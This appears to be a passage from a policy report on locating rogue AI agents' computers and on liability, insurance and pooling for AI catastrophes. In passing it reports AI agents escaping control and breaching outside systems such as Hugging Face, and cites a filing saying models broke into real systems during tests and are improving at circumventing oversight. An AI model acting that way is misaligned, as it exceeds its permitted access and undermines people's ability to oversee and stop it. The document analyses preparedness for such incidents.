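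Even if the order had survived, it would have done little to help find a running model. Its threshold is equivalent to around 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 calculations per second on common AI work. The agents in the earlier example needed 20 chips. The order was better suited to tracking who could train a frontier model.

The most promising replacement in late 2026 came from grid regulation. In its review of the 2024 event, NERC asked whether large power users should have to register. On July 16, 2026, six days before the largest transfer yet, FERC ordered NERC to write enforceable standards for data centers. NERC must submit the first by December 31. Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, expects mandatory rules on staying connected through a disturbance to follow quickly, and PJM expects them in 2027.

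NERC's draft would require the owners and operators of computing sites that use at least 50 MW and connect at 100 kilovolts or more to register. Regulators would know who runs the largest data centers, but the registration is not designed to show who rents the servers or what they run on them. The threshold is also high for finding the computers a model runs on. If a server with eight AI chips draws 10 kilowatts, a site just below 50 MW could hold almost 5,000 such servers without having to register, leaving aside the power for cooling.

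A cloud provider's customer records could fill part of this gap. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could be used for malicious hacking. That rule, too, was unfinished when Biden left office. An identity check would catch a customer using a false name, but the agent in the Brown example works through its deployer's verified account, so the check would find a real, paying company.

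Lawmakers have also proposed tracking the chips themselves. As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would require advanced AI chips to have a way of verifying their location before export. Its main purpose is to catch smuggling to China, so it would not locate chips that stay in the United States. One proposed method times a chip's reply to a server at a known location. Signals travel through fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. That might establish which country a chip is in, but someone responding to an AI failure would need to know which building it is in.

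In the European Union, developers must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model crosses a training threshold of 10^25 calculations. The notice identifies the company and the model but not where the model runs. A separate energy-efficiency rule requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, a hundredth of NERC's threshold, to report to a European database each year. Europe may therefore end up with a better list of sites than the United States. However, the database is meant to measure energy use, and emergency officials would need permission to search it and a quick way to do so.

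China relies more on identifying companies and users. Providers of public generative AI services must register with the internet regulator, and its Cybersecurity Law requires companies that sell network access to verify their customers' identities. These rules help officials find someone to question, but don't give them a record of where the computers are.

### What a modest plan would cost

A modest American plan might consist of a list of emergency contacts, a registry of sites and a yearly drill. The number of sites is uncertain, but Dissent in Bloom (2026), in the newsletter *Are You Afraid of the Dark?*, gives a rough count of 5,000 data centers. Every other figure in the table is an assumption, including $100 an hour for data center staff and $250,000 a year for each official.

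| Part of the plan | Assumed work each year | Yearly cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contact list | 5 hours at each of 5,000 sites, and 5 officials | $3.75 million |
| Site registry | 40 hours at each of 5,000 sites, 20 officials, and $5 million for a secure database | $30 million |
| Drill | 50 sites, at $200,000 each | $10 million |
| Total | | about $44 million |

If Americans invest $300 billion a year in data centers, which is probably an underestimate, the whole plan would cost about 1.5 cents for every $100 invested. Even if these figures are wrong by a factor of ten, the plan would not be expensive for the industry.

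Despite its low cost, the plan may not be worth buying. In the worked example of a $50 billion disaster with a 1% yearly chance, it would have to remove about 9% of the risk to pay for itself. But it would help mainly in emergencies like the one in the Brown paper, where the machines are identifiable and the developer can't stop them. If such emergencies make up a tenth of the total risk, the plan would have to prevent almost 90% of them, which is too much to expect. The contact list alone would have to prevent only about one in 13 to pay for itself.

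The contact list is therefore the best place to start. A registry is harder to justify on these assumptions, though it becomes much more attractive if NERC or another regulator already collects most of the information.

### Objections to a registry

A registry could itself be dangerous, because a saboteur or a foreign intelligence service could use it to learn where the most valuable chips are, who guards them and how much backup power they have. The government could reduce that risk by collecting only locations and contacts, leaving wiring plans and fuel records with the operators. Responders would then have to ask the operators for those details during an emergency.

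Someone could also pretend to be an official and order a data center to shut down computers used by a competitor or a hospital. The operator would need a way to check each order, such as calling back on a number it already has. The drill should include a few fake orders along with the genuine practice ones.

Privacy is a bigger concern for cloud accounts than for buildings. A provider's customer list can reveal which companies are working together or which journalists rent servers. Providers could keep these records themselves and release them only under a court order or in a legally defined emergency. But getting a court order means going through the slow process that Colgan and colleagues describe, and nobody has agreed on how to define such an emergency.

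Small operators would object to the paperwork, and 40 hours a year is a real burden for a company with a few employees. Exempting them would save most of the money if most sites are small. But an agent that needs three servers could run at an exempt site, so the exemption would leave out many of the sites that are hardest to find by other means.

A list also goes out of date. If a fifth of the contacts change each year and nobody updates them, only about half will be correct after three years. Officials could find the errors by calling every number once a year, at night. No US agency clearly has the job of making those calls, which is a likelier reason for not having a list than cost. On the assumptions above, the list would cost each site about $500 a year in staff time.

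## Who would pay for an AI catastrophe

A developer that had to pay for all the harm its models did would have good reason to fund contact lists and shutdown drills even if no official ordered them. Liability law is supposed to create this incentive. If courts make companies compensate their victims, a company saves money by preventing any accident whose expected cost is higher than the cost of prevention.

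Insurance can strengthen that incentive. Insurers can charge careful customers less, and they sometimes gain more from prevention than the customers do. LawAI, a legal research institute, uses the example of fire insurance. A homeowner who fireproofs a house also protects the neighbors but earns nothing for protecting them. A company that insures the whole street saves money when a fire doesn't spread, so it has more reason to encourage fireproofing.

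This works only if the company or its insurer can pay for the damage. For very large losses, neither may be able to.

### A firm that can pay a tenth of the damage

As Shavell showed, a firm that can't pay for all the harm it might do has too little reason to prevent it. Suppose the capped firm in the worked example is an AI developer that can pay at most $5 billion toward a $50 billion disaster, which has a 1% chance of happening each year. The developer's expected loss is $50 million a year, a tenth of society's. The table shows what different improvements are worth to the developer and to society, in millions of dollars a year.

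| Improvement | Value to society | Value to the developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halve the chance of disaster | 250 | 25 |
| Halve the harm, to $25 billion | 250 | 0 |
| Reduce the harm to $5 billion | 450 | 0 |
| Reduce the harm to $4 billion | 460 | 10 |

Halving the chance of a catastrophe is worth a tenth as much to the developer as to society. The developer gains nothing from halving the harm, because it would still pay $5 billion.

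This matters for preparedness because a tested shutdown switch or a phone number for reaching a cloud provider at night does little to stop an AI incident from starting, but can limit how far it spreads. Liability may therefore give a developer no reason to prepare for a catastrophe, even though it gives some reason to prevent one.

Shavell's model treats the size of the loss as fixed. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, let the firm change it. When a firm can reduce only the harm and not the chance of an accident, they find that it either takes the socially best precautions or takes none. It takes them only if

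t ≥ h + x/p

where t is the most the firm can pay, x is the yearly cost of the best precautions, h is the harm that remains with them in place, and p is the yearly chance of an accident. Suppose a response program costs $20 million a year and would reduce the harm to $4 billion. The right-hand side is $4 billion + $20 million/0.01, or $6 billion. A developer that can pay $5 billion won't buy the program, even though it could afford to compensate every victim of the smaller disaster. One that can pay $7 billion will.

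A firm that neglects emergency response may still work hard on prevention. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest use the example of a shipowner who can buy better navigation equipment, lifeboats or both. An owner without lifeboats will lose more in a shipwreck, so may spend more on navigation than an owner who has them. This could help explain why Mengesha found so little about joint emergency response in developers' safety policies. But developers might also concentrate on testing because they know how to do it.

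A negligence rule can also give a capped firm more reason than strict liability does to prepare for emergencies. Suppose a $40 million response program would halve the harm. Under strict liability, where a developer pays however careful it was, the capped firm gains nothing from the program. If courts would find the firm negligent without the program and careful with it, the program removes its entire $50 million expected bill. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest therefore prefer negligence with full compensation when a firm can affect the size of the harm. The rule would still fail for the $100 million defense in the worked example, because being negligent costs the developer only $50 million a year. Judges would also need to know what careful emergency planning looks like, in a field with few established standards.

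### What insurers exclude

Until recently, many business policies neither mentioned AI nor excluded it. The law firm Fenwick says insurers are moving away from this ambiguity, more often by excluding AI than by explicitly covering it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI that insurers can add to general liability policies.

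The broader form, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. A narrower form, in the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), excludes only personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that ISO's definition of generative AI includes any machine-learning system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including code. An AI agent that writes and runs a harmful program would probably meet that definition.

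The forms are optional, but a lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) has seen more and more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use them. State commissioners had approved over 80% of requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies by April 2026, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). AllMind's *AI is too risky to insure* names Great American and W. R. Berkley among the insurers that have asked. Futurism's *Mind Your P's and C's* reports that AIG also filed requests but said it had "no plans" to use the exclusions yet. Approvals therefore overstate how much cover has disappeared.

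Most of these policies belong to businesses that use AI, not to the developers. A hospital that loses its AI cover may ask its supplier to promise compensation instead, which moves the risk back to the developer.

Some companies do sell insurance against AI failures, but in modest amounts. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI products since 2018, and a startup called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company has advertised policies of up to $50 million for damage by AI agents. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one of its sources said the real figure was much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 0.6% of the loss in the example.

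### Why shared failures are expensive to insure

Aon, a large insurance broker, says insurers could absorb a single $400 million loss from AI but not thousands of losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $10 million. It expects ten claims a year, or $100 million. If the failures are independent, it will get more than 20 claims in only about one year in 600, so $200 million is nearly always enough to cover a year's claims.

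Now suppose all 1,000 businesses use the same model, and the only danger is a fault that would harm all of them at once. The expected loss is still $100 million a year, but in one year out of a hundred the insurer will owe $10 billion. It needs investors willing to put that much at risk. If they want an extra 5% a year, the insurer must collect $500 million on top of the $100 million in expected claims, so its customers pay six times as much for the same average payout.

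Insurers already have this problem with cloud computing. The Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body for people who price insurance, has published advice to reconsider estimates of how often cyberattacks will happen, particularly where many customers depend on one provider, such as Amazon or Microsoft for cloud services. Those services have contributed to recent near misses.

The shortage may ease with time. The news site Semafor compares it to cyber insurance in the 2010s, when insurers with little historical data had massive losses, then raised premiums, narrowed cover and built better models. That precedent is encouraging for ordinary AI failures, which will generate claims insurers can learn from, but less so for a catastrophe that has never happened.

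A developer can also insure itself through a "captive", an insurance company it owns. OpenAI has discussed setting one up, according to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*. A captive sets money aside for claims, but the money still comes from the developer, and a large claim can exhaust it.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic described these limits in the prospectus it published on October 26, 2026, in preparation for selling shares to the public. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) reports that the company's existing insurance may also be insufficient.

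Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors, a much smaller loss than an AI catastrophe could cause (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The company has also given some indemnities, or promises to cover other parties' losses, with no upper limit.

Anthropic could pay far more than the developer in the example. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its money on hand at $131 billion, enough to cover a $50 billion disaster. But if a disaster cost $1.3 trillion, halving the harm would again save the company nothing. Victims might also have to share the money with other creditors, since Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. But shareholders have more to lose than that money, because bankruptcy would also cost them a valuable business. The $5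 billion limit therefore better describes a smaller developer, or a firm like the one in the Brown example that adapts somebody else's model.

The list of risks in Anthropic's IPO filing runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) calls it unusually candid. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and that its models are getting better at circumventing oversight. *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company also told investors that delaying a release for more safety testing could hurt its competitive position. Mowshowitz disagrees that the filing is candid and thinks Anthropic downplayed both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

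Even a candid prospectus does little to strengthen a company's incentive to invest in defenses. Companies list risks partly so that shareholders can't later sue them for hiding something, and shareholders can lose no more than the price of their shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic wrote little about the risks to everyone else and proposes a second prospectus for the public. Outsiders could learn from it what risks they face, but someone would still have to pay to reduce those risks.

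### How nuclear power shares the bill

American nuclear companies had a similar problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor. In the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, Congress added $500 million of government coverage and capped liability for an accident at the combined $560 million. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with an industry pool.

Today the operator of a large nuclear reactor must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country owes up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, in yearly installments. With about 95 reactors, these payments would total roughly $16 billion. Above that, the companies' liability ends, and Congress has promised to decide what else to do for the victims. In 2024 Congress extended the system to 2065.

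Critics call the cap a subsidy because the industry gets free protection against larger accidents. The Japanese government has estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion. If an American accident cost $150 billion, it would exceed the cap by $134 billion. If the chance of such an accident were 1 in 100,000 per reactor each year, the protection would be worth $1.3 million a year per reactor, and at 1 in 10,000 it would be worth $13 million. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office estimated its value at about $600,000, less than 1% of the cost of nuclear electricity. There have been too few severe accidents to show which figure is closest.

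Defenders of the liability cap reply that an operator that owed $150 billion would go bankrupt, so without the cap, victims might collect less than the $16 billion the pool guarantees. This is probably true, but the cap could still cost taxpayers money, because they would be under heavy pressure to cover the damages the pool didn't.

Suppose a pool of ten AI developers, each able to pay $5 billion, must split the cost of a disaster that any of them causes. The pool can cover the full $50 billion in harm, so halving the harm saves it $25 billion. As a group, the developers therefore have as much incentive as society has to demand shutdown drills from every member. Each developer alone still gains only a tenth of the benefit, but they could solve this problem by contract, like the ten companies in the worked example.

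A pool of AI developers would be harder to run than the nuclear operators' pool under the Price-Anderson Act. There are far fewer AI developers than reactors, they compete fiercely, and a disaster at one could destroy the revenue the others need to pay their share. Nuclear operators also need a license from a regulator that can shut them down. But the nuclear pool also caps what operators owe, so they would save nothing by reducing a $150 billion accident to $75 billion.

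### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that developers pay before a catastrophe happens. He argues that when an AI system does modest harm in a way that could have been catastrophic, courts should add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk the developer took. Hugging Face, for example, might recover the cost of rebuilding its servers plus a much larger sum based on the harm a similar escape could have done.

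In the $50 billion example, the developer can't pay $45 billion of the harm, which leaves an expected $450 million a year uncovered. Suppose there is also a 10% chance each year of a near miss that does $10 million in damage. If a court charged the developer $4.5 billion for each near miss, it would expect to pay that $450 million a year. A response plan that halved the harm would leave only $20 billion uncovered, so the right charge would fall to $2 billion. The plan would then save the developer $250 million a year, which is its full value to society, whereas under ordinary liability it would save the developer nothing.

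The calculation depends on there being at least about nine near misses for each catastrophe. With fewer, the charge would exceed the $5 billion the developer can pay. It also requires a court to estimate the chance and size of a disaster that has never happened. If the true chance is 0.1%, the charge should be $450 million, and experts could easily disagree by that much.

American law is another obstacle. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for reckless or malicious behavior. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards more than nine times the actual harm would be constitutional, and a $4.5 billion award for $10 million in harm would be 450 times. The Court has sometimes considered the harm that might have happened, which would help Weil's case, but a judge would have to accept a very large estimate of that hypothetical harm. Developers would also have a strong reason to hide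 near misses, so the proposal needs mandatory reporting or outside investigators to work.

Insurance probably wouldn't weaken the penalty much. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) lists a new punitive damages exclusion among the standard forms proposed for 2026. A developer without cover for punitive damages would have to pay the award from its own funds, as the proposal intends.

### Compulsory insurance

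A firm whose losses are capped has little reason to insure fully unless a law requires it. At a fair price, $50 billion of cover would cost the developer in the example $500 million a year, and nine-tenths of that would pay for harm it could otherwise leave to the victims. If the law did require full cover and the insurer could see how careful the developer was, halving either the chance or the size of the harm would reduce the annual premium by $250 million, which would remove the incentive problem.

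If the insurer can't see what precautions a developer takes, compulsory insurance can make things worse. A developer whose premium stays the same however careful it is has no reason to be careful, since it no longer risks losing its own $5 billion. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, reaches the same mixed conclusion. An executive at the specialty insurer Mosaic called AI "too much of a black box", which suggests that insurers would struggle to judge whether a model is safe. They could more easily check whether a developer had run a shutdown drill and how long it took, so compulsory insurance may work better for preparedness than for some kinds of prevention.

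The larger problem is that the insurer's liability is also capped. If it sold $300 million of cover, it loses $300 million whether the disaster costs $25 billion or $50 billion. It would want to contain a $200 million incident, and the same drills might help in a larger one, but it would have no financial reason to pay for measures that matter only in a catastrophe.

### Who should be liable

Several American proposals would make it easier to sue developers. The SAFE AI Act, a 2026 discussion draft in Congress, would make them liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). This rule would suit cases like the breaches of Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal, whose victims had no contract governing the agents' behavior. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they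 could check precautions that liability gives companies no incentive to take.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has written a model state bill that would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm and void contracts that shift the cost from the developer to others. The institute says victims should not have to prove negligence or a defect. This helps when the evidence is inside a model that even its developer doesn't fully understand. But strict liability doesn't increase what a developer can pay, and it weakens the extra reward for care that a negligence rule offers.

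Other drafts borrow from product liability. The AI LEAD Act would let the U.S. attorney general, state attorneys general and private parties sue over defective design or a failure to warn. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would require both developers and the companies that deploy their models to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

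Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported Illinois's SB 3444, which would protect developers from liability for "critical harms", including the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in property damage. According to the official summary in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the protection applies only if the developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

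Society might gain by trading liability for enforced precautions if liability gives a developer only a tenth of the right incentive. Nuclear operators got a liability cap in a similar bargain, but they had to buy insurance and submit to inspections. Under SB 3444, a merely negligent developer could keep its protection from liability by publishing documents, which costs far less than testing an emergency plan.

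The industry objects more broadly that open-ended liability would slow useful innovation, especially where a developer can't foresee what its customers will do. A company facing a large enough bill may withdraw a useful product as well as a dangerous one, so it is too simple to answer, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's one-page summary of the AI LEAD Act does, that companies could keep innovating and would only be accountable for their choices. But withdrawing a product may be the right outcome if it is profitable only because strangers bear its expected losses.

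Compulsory insurance faces a more practical version of the objection. CSIS argues that for many American businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. If no insurer will sell $50 billion of AI cover, a law requiring it would amount to a ban on frontier development. Legislators could require only as much cover as the market can supply, but an insurer that sells a $300 million policy has no financial stake in losses above that amount. Legislators could also require the drills directly. Shavell points out that safety regulation works even when nobody can pay for the harm. Large rewards for success did not get Texas power plants ready for winter, and equipment inspections may work better than rewards for AI developers too.
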